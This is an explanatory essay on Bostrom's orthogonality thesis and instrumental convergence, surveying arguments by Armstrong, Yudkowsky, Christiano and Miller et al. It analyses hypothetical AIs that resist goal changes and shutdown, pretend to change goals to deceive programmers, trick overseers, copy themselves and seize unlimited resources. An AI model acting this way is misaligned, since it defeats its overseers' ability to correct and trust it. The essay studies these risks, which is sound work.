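# Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the charge that it makes superintelligence fanatical

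## What did Bostrom claim about intelligence and goals?

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind could in principle have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out under that name in 2012. The usual illustration is a machine far more intelligent than any human whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclip factories to do so. Many people object that nothing so intelligent would be so fanatical. Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who also comments on AI, made this objection in a podcast episode, Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (2026). He said that a superintelligent system will have read every book ever written, and that if it could not examine its own workings and drop the desire for paperclips, it would have less oversight of its own thinking than a human has.

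Critics use the word "fanatical" for behaviour that serves one goal at the expense of everything else. A more neutral term is single-minded pursuit. Bostrom did argue that a superintelligence might behave this way, but his argument has several steps. The orthogonality thesis is the first, and by itself it is only a claim about which minds are possible.

### Goals, intelligence and utility

Bostrom's thesis concerns only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. It does not cover instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help to achieve a final goal. If someone saves money to travel, and travels simply because she likes it, saving is an instrumental goal and travel is a final one. Instrumental goals change all the time as an agent learns more about its situation.

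In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which we can call instrumental intelligence. General intelligence is broader: it is ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks that humans can do, which may include judging whether a goal is worth having. Israetel's objection relies on this broad sense. Bostrom chose the narrow sense deliberately because he wanted to know what different kinds of systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting a philosopher's standard of full rationality. On this view, Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational and still plan well.

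A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom gave an early version of this definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the relevant fields. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because its skill covers one narrow field. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loose-knit to count as a single intellect.

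"General wisdom" is an awkward item on that list because it may include knowing which goals are worth pursuing. If it does, a superintelligence in the 2003 sense has something that the 2012 sense of "intelligence" leaves out, and a critic can fairly ask which of the two senses applies to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom's position has been that an agent can know which goals are worth pursuing without wanting to pursue them. In 2003 he granted that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but he still left it to the designers to specify what the machine would want.

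Decision theorists often represent an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose that a machine's utility is simply the number of paperclips it makes, and that it must choose between two plans. The old factory will certainly make 100 paperclips. A new factory has a 60% chance of making 200 and a 40% chance of making none. The expected utilities are:

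- old factory: 1 × 100 = 100
- new factory: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120

So the machine builds the new factory. If we change only the utility function, so that any outcome with at least 100 paperclips scores 1 and anything less scores 0, the old factory has an expected utility of 1 and the new one 0.6, and the machine stays with the old factory. Its forecasts and its skill at making them are unchanged. This is roughly the separation Bostrom has in mind between predictions and goals. The example assumes that a mind divides that neatly, which some critics deny. Bostrom states the thesis without mentioning utility functions, though he uses them elsewhere in the 2012 paper.

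### The thesis in the 2012 paper

Bostrom begins by warning against attributing human motives to other minds. He writes that the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. He borrows another example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points to old pulp magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if any creature would find her attractive. An alien would have evolved, so one might expect it to care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi for ever, or maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone (the part of space and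 time that it could ever affect).

He then states the thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He immediately restates it slightly more weakly, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal".

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along the horizontal axis and final goals along the vertical one, each point stands for a possible agent. A dim paperclip-maker and a brilliant one sit at the same height, while a brilliant philanthropist sits on the same vertical line as the brilliant paperclip-maker. The picture is loose, since goals do not fall into a single order, but it conveys the idea that moving along one axis does not force a move along the other. Bostrom's reason is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal.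 He describes his case for the thesis as brief, and Stuart Armstrong, whom he thanks in the paper, later argued for it at length.

The word "orthogonality" can also suggest statistical independence, meaning that knowing how intelligent a mind is wouldn't help predict its goals. The thesis doesn't require this. It would hold even if most intelligent minds had decent goals, or if most had strange ones, as long as other combinations remained possible. *Superintelligence 9*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, lists as a question worth investigating whether we should expect some correlation between intelligence and final goals in AI systems that people build from scratch.

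### Where the paperclips came from

The paperclip machine dates from Bostrom's 2003 essay, where it appears twice. Press accounts sometimes wrongly trace it to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026) does.

Bostrom first mentions a paperclip-making superintelligence in a list of ways in which superintelligence differs from other technologies. He writes that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel. It could also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the essay, he uses the paperclip maker as an example of an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing its goal system, and it starts turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip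 factories.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a machine could have such a goal. The further claims that it would fight to keep the goal and that it would expand without limit need separate support. Bostrom argued briefly that the machine would resist a change of goal, because an agent whose top goal is X judges every option by its effect on X, and turning itself into an agent that wants Y would usually be bad for X. He said the argument applies if the superintelligence has "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal", and he thought that human beings might have no top goal. In 2003 he saw the resistance that critics find absurd in the paperclip machine as a safety feature. He recommended building a superintelligence with this kind of goal structure, because one that began with a friendly top goal would stay friendly.

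### Limits that Bostrom set himself

The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions, and Bostrom names several. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. An agent may count as having a goal only if the goal has a working connection to how the agent makes decisions, which also requires processing power and perhaps intelligence. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

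Bostrom adds the most important restriction in a footnote. The thesis implies that nearly any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but not that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings. The thesis therefore doesn't establish how likely a paperclip machine is.

Bostrom argues that even if the thesis is true, we could predict some of what a superintelligence would do, in three ways. We could know what goal its competent designers meant to give it. If it is a copy of a human brain and inherits that person's motives, we could rely on what we know about the person. We could also work out which means are useful for almost any goal. This third approach leads to his related claim of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek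 some of the same means, such as resources and survival.

The 2012 paper also makes a claim that is easy to confuse with the thesis. Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with a human-like set of values. In his conclusion he says the same about calculating the decimals of pi, this time adding "probably". The claim is a forecast about engineering, and it could turn out wrong even if the thesis is true.

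### The comparison with Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact without having to change its final goals. Bostrom uses this view to support his thesis but does not rely on it.

He is cautious because Hume's view is contested. *Superintelligence 9* excerpts John Danaher's review of the 2014 book. Danaher describes what he calls the motivating belief objection, which holds that some true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them and that greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, so a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have others. Bostrom has three replies that do not depend on Hume's view. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its beliefs. Second, high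 intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. Third, someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Danaher thinks a committed moral realist (someone who holds that there are moral facts to discover) will reject the first reply, since on that view moral beliefs are the most likely to override everything else. He finds the second harder to defeat, and it does seem the best of the three. It also depends most on the narrow sense of "intelligence", because a machine that merely plans well has no evident need to discover what is right.

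### From the paper to the book

Bostrom restated the thesis in *Superintelligence* and softened it slightly. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog essay, compares the two passages. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that each point on the graph was a logically possible agent "modulo some weak constraints". The book drops the word "weak" and refers to "some qualifications" instead of constraints. Its one-line statement of the thesis keeps the "more or less" version but omits the phrase about axes along which agents can "freely vary". In both texts, Bostrom gives the same examples of constraints and insists that they should not obscure the main point.

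*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* then argues that the change is too small. Limits of memory and processing power rule out countless goals, and logic and physics rule out countless others that would undermine themselves. Strictly speaking, these qualifications defeat the thesis. They leave the more modest claim that final goals could vary among intelligent beings far more than we would expect from knowing humans and animals.

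This is a fair criticism of the words "freely vary", and the book is better for omitting them. But it gives little help to anyone who finds the paperclip machine implausible. The goals it rules out are either too complex for a small mind or self-defeating. Wanting paperclips is simple, and a machine that wants them has every reason to stay intelligent.

### Bostrom's recent statements

Bostrom's recent optimism about superintelligence is a view about which gambles are worth taking, though it can look like a change of heart. His 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people now alive, who will otherwise die of age and disease. According to Exame, in his model superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it causes human extinction stays below about 97%. He calls himself a "fretful optimist" in a Wired interview relayed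 in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. The paper's calculation treats extinction as a real possibility, so it gives no sign that he now expects great intelligence to bring good goals with it.

In Raskin's undated *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom called the present difficulties with alignment (getting AI systems to act on the values people intend) "an unfortunate vindication". He did not mention the thesis there, and his own 2012 footnote treats the practical difficulty as a separate matter. In another undated interview, Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he said that things had in some ways gone better than one might have feared: existing systems come close to human level, use natural language and understand human concepts, although alignment remains far from solved. That gives some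 reason to doubt his old forecast about engineering. If a system already grasps human concepts, it is less obvious that counting sand is the easier goal to give it, though grasping a concept is different from caring about what it stands for.

In an interview for NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, Bostrom said that current AI systems can discuss moral philosophy better than many philosophers, but that whether they have any motive to do what they conclude is right is "a separate component". He compared this to "a psychopath who's really clever and has read all the philosophy" but does not care about what is good. He did not name the orthogonality thesis, but this is its central idea applied to existing machines. The comparison supports only part of the thesis. A clever psychopath lacks moral concern but presumably still wants money, comfort and admiration, as other people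 do, so he is not an example of an intelligent agent that wants only paperclips.

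## Why think that any goal can go with high intelligence?

No known intelligent being wants only paperclips, so the case for the orthogonality thesis has to rest on argument. The central argument, to which Bostrom gave a single sentence in 2012, is that a search procedure good at finding plans for curing diseases could also be used to find plans for making paperclips.

### A planner with a replaceable goal

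Suppose that a simple planner controls one machine for three hours. In each hour it chooses one of three actions: build another machine, have every machine make 10 paperclips, or have every machine cook 10 meals. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans. The planner lists them all, predicts the result of each, scores the results and picks the plan with the highest score. Five of the plans look like this:

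| Plan | Paperclips | Meals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clips, clips, clips | 30 | 0 |
| build, clips, clips | 40 | 0 |
| build, build, clips | 30 | 0 |
| build, clips, meals | 20 | 20 |
| build, meals, meals | 0 | 40 |

If the scoring rule counts paperclips, the planner builds a second machine and then makes 40 paperclips. If the rule counts meals instead, the planner uses the same code to list plans and predict their results, but it builds a second machine and then cooks 40 meals. The first hour is the same under both rules because a second machine helps with either goal, which is a small case of instrumental convergence.

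The planner can list every plan only because the problem is tiny. With twenty hours there would be about 3.5 billion plans, and realistic problems are far larger. An intelligent planner has to guess which plans are worth considering, and some of the shortcuts it uses will suit one goal better than another. For example, a mind that has spent years on paperclips knows much more about wire than about soup. So its goal may have shaped much more of the mind than a single scoring rule.

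Yudkowsky answers this in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. Suppose that aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would do whatever scientific research helped, and we would still remember to eat. If minds like ours can plan well for paperclips when someone pays them, he argues, there could also be a mind that plans just as well because it wants paperclips.

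The story shows that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for other things. But the people in it want the money, so they pursue paperclips as an instrumental goal, and the thesis is about final goals. A critic can accept the story and still doubt that a mind this capable could want paperclips for their own sake.

### Armstrong's case that such minds can exist

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for the thesis at much greater length. He concedes that it is false taken literally and defends a restricted version: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal is too complex if, for example, the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. He uses "intelligence" in much the same narrow sense as Bostrom. He asks only which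 agents can exist. Since we can always make an agent less intelligent, he needs to argue only about highly intelligent ones.

He starts with AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It treats every computer program that could have produced its observations so far as a hypothesis about the world. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all these hypotheses by weight. No computer could run AIXI exactly, though computable approximations exist. The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for, so the reward could come from a paperclip counter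 or a measure of human health.

This argument has a gap, because AIXI would do just as well by tampering with its paperclip counter as by making paperclips. Arbital concedes that a computable version of AIXI can have goals only about its sensory input, and that it would be hard to rework the design to pursue large diamonds in the outside world. Yudkowsky replies that the thesis requires only one possible design for each goal, not that every design accept every goal. That is fair, but AIXI then shows only that any reward signal can go with great intelligence, which is less than Armstrong needs. Armstrong sets aside the problems of measuring a goal in a footnote.

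Armstrong then turns to machines that could physically exist. He imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and the goal of making paperclips, trying to design a machine that would pursue the same goal in our universe. If the agent would succeed, then a suitable design exists, even though the agent itself is impossible. Anyone who denies that such a design exists has to say that the agent would fail, that a human society with a million years and vast resources would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong also counts a human society as a kind of algorithm, so they must say that a rich society that badly wanted to make paperclips could not do it.

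Armstrong lists these consequences because they sound absurd. But he admits that they all follow from denying the thesis, so they are not separate evidence against that denial. Someone who thinks that a great intellect cannot have paperclips as its final goal will say that the designer fails. The society example is harder to dismiss, but a society might make paperclips for pay or under threat, as in the story about the aliens. This would not trouble Armstrong, because he says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

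### From machines that can exist to machines we could build

Even if an AI with a given goal is possible in principle, people might not be able to build it. Armstrong therefore argues separately that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can give it almost any goal. He defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average person, perhaps counting only tasks that can be done over the internet.

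If engineers build the AI around an explicit utility function, they can swap the function, as we did with the planner. Armstrong accepts that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not work this way. His best argument for these cases starts from human variety. Humans include saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and people who enjoyed public executions. He thinks we could build an AI with any goal a person has ever had, most obviously by copying that person's brain in software, and then use rewards to push the goal further than any human has taken it. He also imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe", though he calls this more speculative.

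This suggests that the range of possible goals is wide, but it doesn't show that the range includes making paperclips and nothing else. Human goals, however strange, come mixed with hunger, affection, boredom and so on, and no human is known to have had a single final goal as narrow as the paperclip machine's. The operation on the charity worker would have to remove those feelings as well.

Armstrong also argues from coercion. People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and their intelligence is unchanged while they do it. He proposes building the gunman and the victim into one AI. A simple component measures progress towards making paperclips and punishes or erases the rest of the system if progress is poor. The rest of the system is intelligent and wants above all to survive, so the whole machine works hard and cleverly at making paperclips. But the intelligent part still wants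 only to survive, and would presumably disable the gunman if it could. Armstrong replies that if this part is anything like a human, it will come to share the gunman's goals, as some hostages do. That seems weak support for a claim about machines in general.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because the process that produces one might not be able to reach every goal. The thesis could fail through "convergence", where all superintelligences of human design end up with one of a small set of goals, or through "incompleteness", where only some large categories of goals are out of reach. He argues that convergence is very unlikely, since it would have to happen even when the designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. A system improving itself would also try to prevent it, because changing its goal would usually be bad for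 the goal it already has. He grants that the same argument is weaker against incompleteness.

His most interesting argument here concerns oracles, superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Suppose we attach an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks what would happen if it took various actions, then does whatever the oracle predicts will yield the most paperclips. Armstrong counts the pair as a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips. The pair might be rather limited, because a human-level mind has to think of the questions, but the AI could also ask the oracle which questions to ask, so the limit may not matter much.

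By the end of the paper, Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis is committed to a long list of claims, including these:

- For some goals, a being that has the goal and is able to build a superintelligence still cannot build one that shares it.
- Such goals cannot arise by accident either.
- Nobody can build an oracle or a general-purpose planner, or redirect a superintelligence's planning ability to a new purpose.
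- A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
- No trick that anyone could think of would succeed in constraining its goals.

Someone who believes that no superintelligence could ever serve a trivial goal seems committed to most of this list. But many sceptics believe something milder, for example that intelligent systems will usually have decent goals, or that a pure paperclip maximiser would be unusually hard to make. They can reject every item on the list. Armstrong says that his results do not prove the thesis for agents we could build, and that its main use for designers is as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

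### Would such a mind be at a disadvantage?

Yudkowsky goes further than Armstrong. The weak form of the thesis, as he calls it, is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. His strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. He argues that if a superintelligence could achieve some outcome when aliens paid it to, an agent that wanted the outcome for its own sake could do at least as well.

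The strong form of the thesis could turn out to be false. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only if something stopped it from noticing that the goal was pointless, and this blind spot also made it worse at science. A superintelligence that was paid to make paperclips would have no blind spot and would outperform it, and Yudkowsky says the strong form would then be wrong. He could have avoided this risk by counting the difficulty of keeping the goal as part of the difficulty of the goal itself, but then the thesis would be true whatever happened. He wants it to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", because he uses it to predict what real machines could do.

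One of his supporting arguments is that the space of possible minds is enormous, so any claim that no possible mind has a certain property is probably wrong. As he recognises, the same argument would show that some very intelligent minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. There may be such minds, but we would expect the mistake to hold them back. A vast space can also obey strict rules. As a sceptical reader commented on the page, there are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorisations.

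Yudkowsky concedes that the size of the space of possible minds supports only a very weak version of the thesis. His better argument is that wanting paperclips involves no mistake. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, imagines birds that feel it is correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. An alien with a different goal is not disagreeing with the birds about whether thirteen is correct. A mind that gets sums wrong will build bad bridges, but wanting paperclips does not require getting any sums wrong. Critics who believe that moral facts necessarily motivate anyone who understands them will not accept the comparison.

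The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more practical doubt in the comments. Yudkowsky was about 99% confident in the thesis, and he proposed as a test that a paperclip maximiser should be able to reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought that 99% was far too confident, even if the required efficiency was only 50%. He suggested several ways the thesis might fail. A powerful system may contain many internal processes that tend to multiply whether or not this serves the system's goals, and an agent with a fixed purpose would have to keep spending effort to suppress them. A system that only wanted to spread its own influence could let them run. Goals about sensory data, like AIXI's, may also take fewer resources to pursue than goals about the outside world.

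If Christiano's doubts are right, they don't support the expectation that a superintelligence will be benevolent. He thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for the goal of making paperclips, and that most plausible failures would be bad news. He did not expect a small handicap to be a disaster, though. In a rough model of two projects racing to take over the world, he estimated that a project that was 5% less productive would still win about 48% of the time.

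### Possible, no harder, or likely?

So there are at least three claims that people might have in mind when they say that intelligence and goals are orthogonal:

- **Possible:** a superintelligence that wants only paperclips could exist.
- **No harder:** making one would take no more complicated a design than making a superintelligence with some other goal.
- **Likely:** if people build a superintelligence, it will probably have a goal like this, or at least one that is bad for us.

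Armstrong argues mainly that highly intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible, and Yudkowsky's strong form is close to the claim that they are no harder to make. Even the stronger claim doesn't imply anything about what engineers will find easy with the methods they actually use, or what they will choose to build. Similarly, car makers could in principle design cars for almost any purpose, but nearly all design them for transport.

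Some critics charge that writers on AI risk defend the claim that highly intelligent minds with harmful goals are possible, which is hard to dispute, and then rely on the claim that they are likely. The name of the thesis makes the two claims easier to confuse, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Disaster would look almost certain if intelligence and goals were uncorrelated, only a tiny fraction of possible goals were safe for humans, and building an AI were like drawing a goal at random. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong defends the last of these assumptions.

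Bostrom's 2012 paper mostly avoids this mistake. He says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility. He concludes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, and a claim about possibility is enough to support that. But two sentences later he joins the thesis to his forecast about engineering, calling a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build. He gives almost no argument for the forecast, and a reader could easily take both claims as a single result.

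The charge has more force against Armstrong. He opens with a list of scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and says that intelligence and ethics seem to vary independently, at least to some extent. That is a claim about correlation among humans, and a few famous scientists are poor evidence for it. He then limits his claim to which agents can exist, but later says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean that few combinations are impossible, which is what he argues for, or that intelligence is no guide to goals, which he doesn't show. He also expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, so he has no reason to treat every goal as equally likely.

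People can accept the orthogonality thesis and still disagree about how likely strange goals are and how dangerous they would be. For example, the essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives might refrain from seizing power, although it calls relying on this "extremely dangerous".

### Agents that change their goals under pressure

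Even the claim that any goal can go with high intelligence is not fully settled, because a goal that could survive in one environment might not survive in another. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes cases in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give up its original goal because it is intelligent.

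In their main story, an AGI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose that it would make a million paperclips if it kept its old goal and survived, but that its chance of surviving is only 10%. With the new goal it would make half as many, with a 90% chance of surviving. In expected paperclips:

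- keep the old goal: 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000
- change the goal: 0.9 × 500,000 = 450,000

An AGI should change its goal if the change would serve the goal it already has. Miller and colleagues say that this will normally happen only if other agents' treatment of the AGI matters to it and those agents can at least partly see its utility function. The same reasoning applies to threats and bargaining. An AGI could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would try it. An AGI that wants to maximize paperclips could even make itself hate green ones, so that future enemies would make green paperclips to hurt it and thereby increase the total number of paperclips.

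In the most extreme case, many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they fail to agree on limits. Suppose each AGI gets more resources the more weight its utility function gives to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy. Any AGI that gives some weight to paperclips instead loses to a rival that gives them less. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, whatever their original goals.

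In the published reviews of the paper, a reviewer for the journal *Philosophies* asked why the AGI could not keep its old goal and behave differently. The final version answers that sometimes the AGI benefits from the change of goal itself. For example, if a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you unless your values change, acting as though they had changed won't save you. Another reviewer objected that an agent with a different decision theory might keep its promises without rewriting its goals. The paper sets that possibility aside, so its examples depend on how the AGI makes decisions as well as on its surroundings.

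The same reviewer worried that readers would take the paper as evidence that AI is safe. Miller and colleagues added "Strong" to the title, making it *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, and added to the abstract that their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about AGI. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak thesis is only that each such pair is compatible in some environment. (Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction.) An AGI that drops its goal because of powerful neighbours is a counterexample to the strong thesis but not to the weak one, since the same AGI could have kept its goal if it had had no such neighbours.

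The weak thesis is enough to support Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals "could in principle be combined". It is also enough for the usual paperclip story, in which the machine is already too powerful to need anyone's trust. Before then, it would probably depend on humans and might have a reason to change its goals. In the paper's story, the AGI considers merely pretending to change them, but decides against it because it would probably be caught. If its programmers had no reliable way of inspecting its goals, pretending would be the better choice by the same reasoning.

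## Why would such a machine pursue its goal without limit?

The orthogonality thesis doesn't specify how hard an agent will pursue its goal. If almost any final goal can go with high intelligence, a superintelligence could want to make as many paperclips as possible, but it could also want to make exactly 32 and then stop, or to do its work with as little energy as it can. The thesis allows these modest goals as much as any others, and nobody would call a machine that had one of them a fanatic.

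The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts something close to the thesis and still thinks that fears of a robot takeover are misplaced. *Superintelligence 12*, another set of notes from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker thinks that people who expect very intelligent robots to depose their masters are projecting the psychology of an alpha male, which natural selection produced in certain primates, onto intelligence in general. Bostrom can agree with this and still worry that a machine with no lust for power might take over because that would help it make paperclips. To support this he needs a second thesis, instrumental convergence.

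### Means that serve almost any goal

Bostrom credits the idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. His main example was a robot that only plays chess. He presented the work at a conference just after Ron Arkin had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some of the audience might be wishing he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro recalls this remark in the text of his talk, posted on his website as *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), and answers that even chess robots could do harm.

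The robot has a reason to acquire computing power, which it needs to choose its moves, and money for chess books and tutors, which would improve its play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also on Omohundro's site, adds that a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one matters less. Each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

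Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people fill out their tax returns because failing to would get in the way of many other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

In Bostrom's version, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these would raise their chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Survival is the simplest example. An agent whose goal lies in the future can often do more for it by still being around, even if it places no value on its own life. But in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the weaker of two AIs with the same goal might destroy itself so that the stronger one can control everything. Software can also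 copy itself, so the survival of a particular machine may matter little. Bostrom therefore treats goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, as more fundamental than survival. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

Greater intelligence is useful for many goals too, but it has drawbacks. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology also takes effort to develop, learn and fit in with everything else, and it may be better only for some people. The handloom weavers who resisted mechanised looms had good reason to do so, even though the looms produced cloth more efficiently.

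People have similar reasons to see a doctor, study and save money, and most of them stop well short of trying to control the world. So instrumental convergence, as described so far, gives no reason to expect a machine to pursue its goal without limit.

### Cheap resources

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would seek more resources than it needs to run its own mind, even if it had no society to impress and so lacked the common human motive of accumulating wealth for status. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences, so more than one planet's worth would be useful. Acquiring more would also become very easy.

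The second reason depends on von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. A single successful probe could reach another star system, build more probes from the material there and send them onwards. Its maker could gradually colonise much of the observable universe this way, provided that no other intelligent life got in the way. Because the maker would only need to launch the first probe, even a small benefit from the extra resources would justify the effort.

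Even an agent that cares only about its home planet would then have a reason to expand. It could use the resources of other galaxies to run computers that work out how best to arrange the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Bostrom thinks the expansion might continue indefinitely even if each addition helped much less than the one before.

He also asks whether an impatient agent would eventually stop. Suppose that launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and returns 3 units a century later, and that the agent values anything it gets a century from now at half as much. The first probe's return is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units today, more than the 1 unit it uses, so the agent launches it. For a probe launched next century, the return and the resources used are both worth half as much today, 0.75 and 0.5, so the return is still larger. The same is true of every later probe,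 so an agent that launches the first one has no reason to stop. But if it valued the next century at only a quarter as much, the first probe's return would be worth 0.75 units, and it would never launch any. Bostrom accordingly lists very heavy discounting of the future among the reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped.

Most of this argument is about a singleton, an agent that has no serious rivals or opposition and can therefore set policy for the whole world. Agents with weaker technology may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. An agent with equally powerful competitors may reach new territory and find that they have already taken everything. Bostrom says that uncertainty about whether other superintelligences exist complicates matters in ways we don't fully understand. Even a singleton might hold back, for example because it has promised to, because it has no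 use for a technology, or because it fears that the technology would make a future rebellion easier.

That last fear could apply to the probes too. Each one is a capable machine that copies itself far from its maker. If the maker isn't certain that every copy will keep the same goal, it has a reason not to build any. So whether a plan is "cheap" depends on its risks as well as its materials. Bostrom's argument works best for a singleton that can trust its copies to keep its goal.

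If the conditions hold, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate threats. It might cooperate with humans while that was the best way to get more digits. Bostrom warns that it would destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits by doing so.

### The machine that wants 32 paperclips

In a footnote, Bostrom argues that giving the machine a goal it can finish may not stop it from pursuing that goal without limit. His example is an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips.

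We can attach some illustrative numbers to his argument. Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if 32 proper paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. It has made them and is 99% sure that they meet the specification, so its expected utility is 0.99. It can now stop, or it can check the paperclips and repair any faults, which halves the remaining doubt:

| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected utility |
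| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 0.0625% | 0.000625 |
| 5 | 0.0625% | 0.0313% | 0.00031 |
| 6 | 0.0313% | 0.0156% | 0.00016 |
| 7 | 0.0156% | 0.0078% | 0.00008 |

The gains add up to no more than 0.01, however many rows the table has. But if checking has no downside and no other action would achieve more, another check is always better than stopping. So the machine never stops, and it keeps acquiring resources to carry out more checks.

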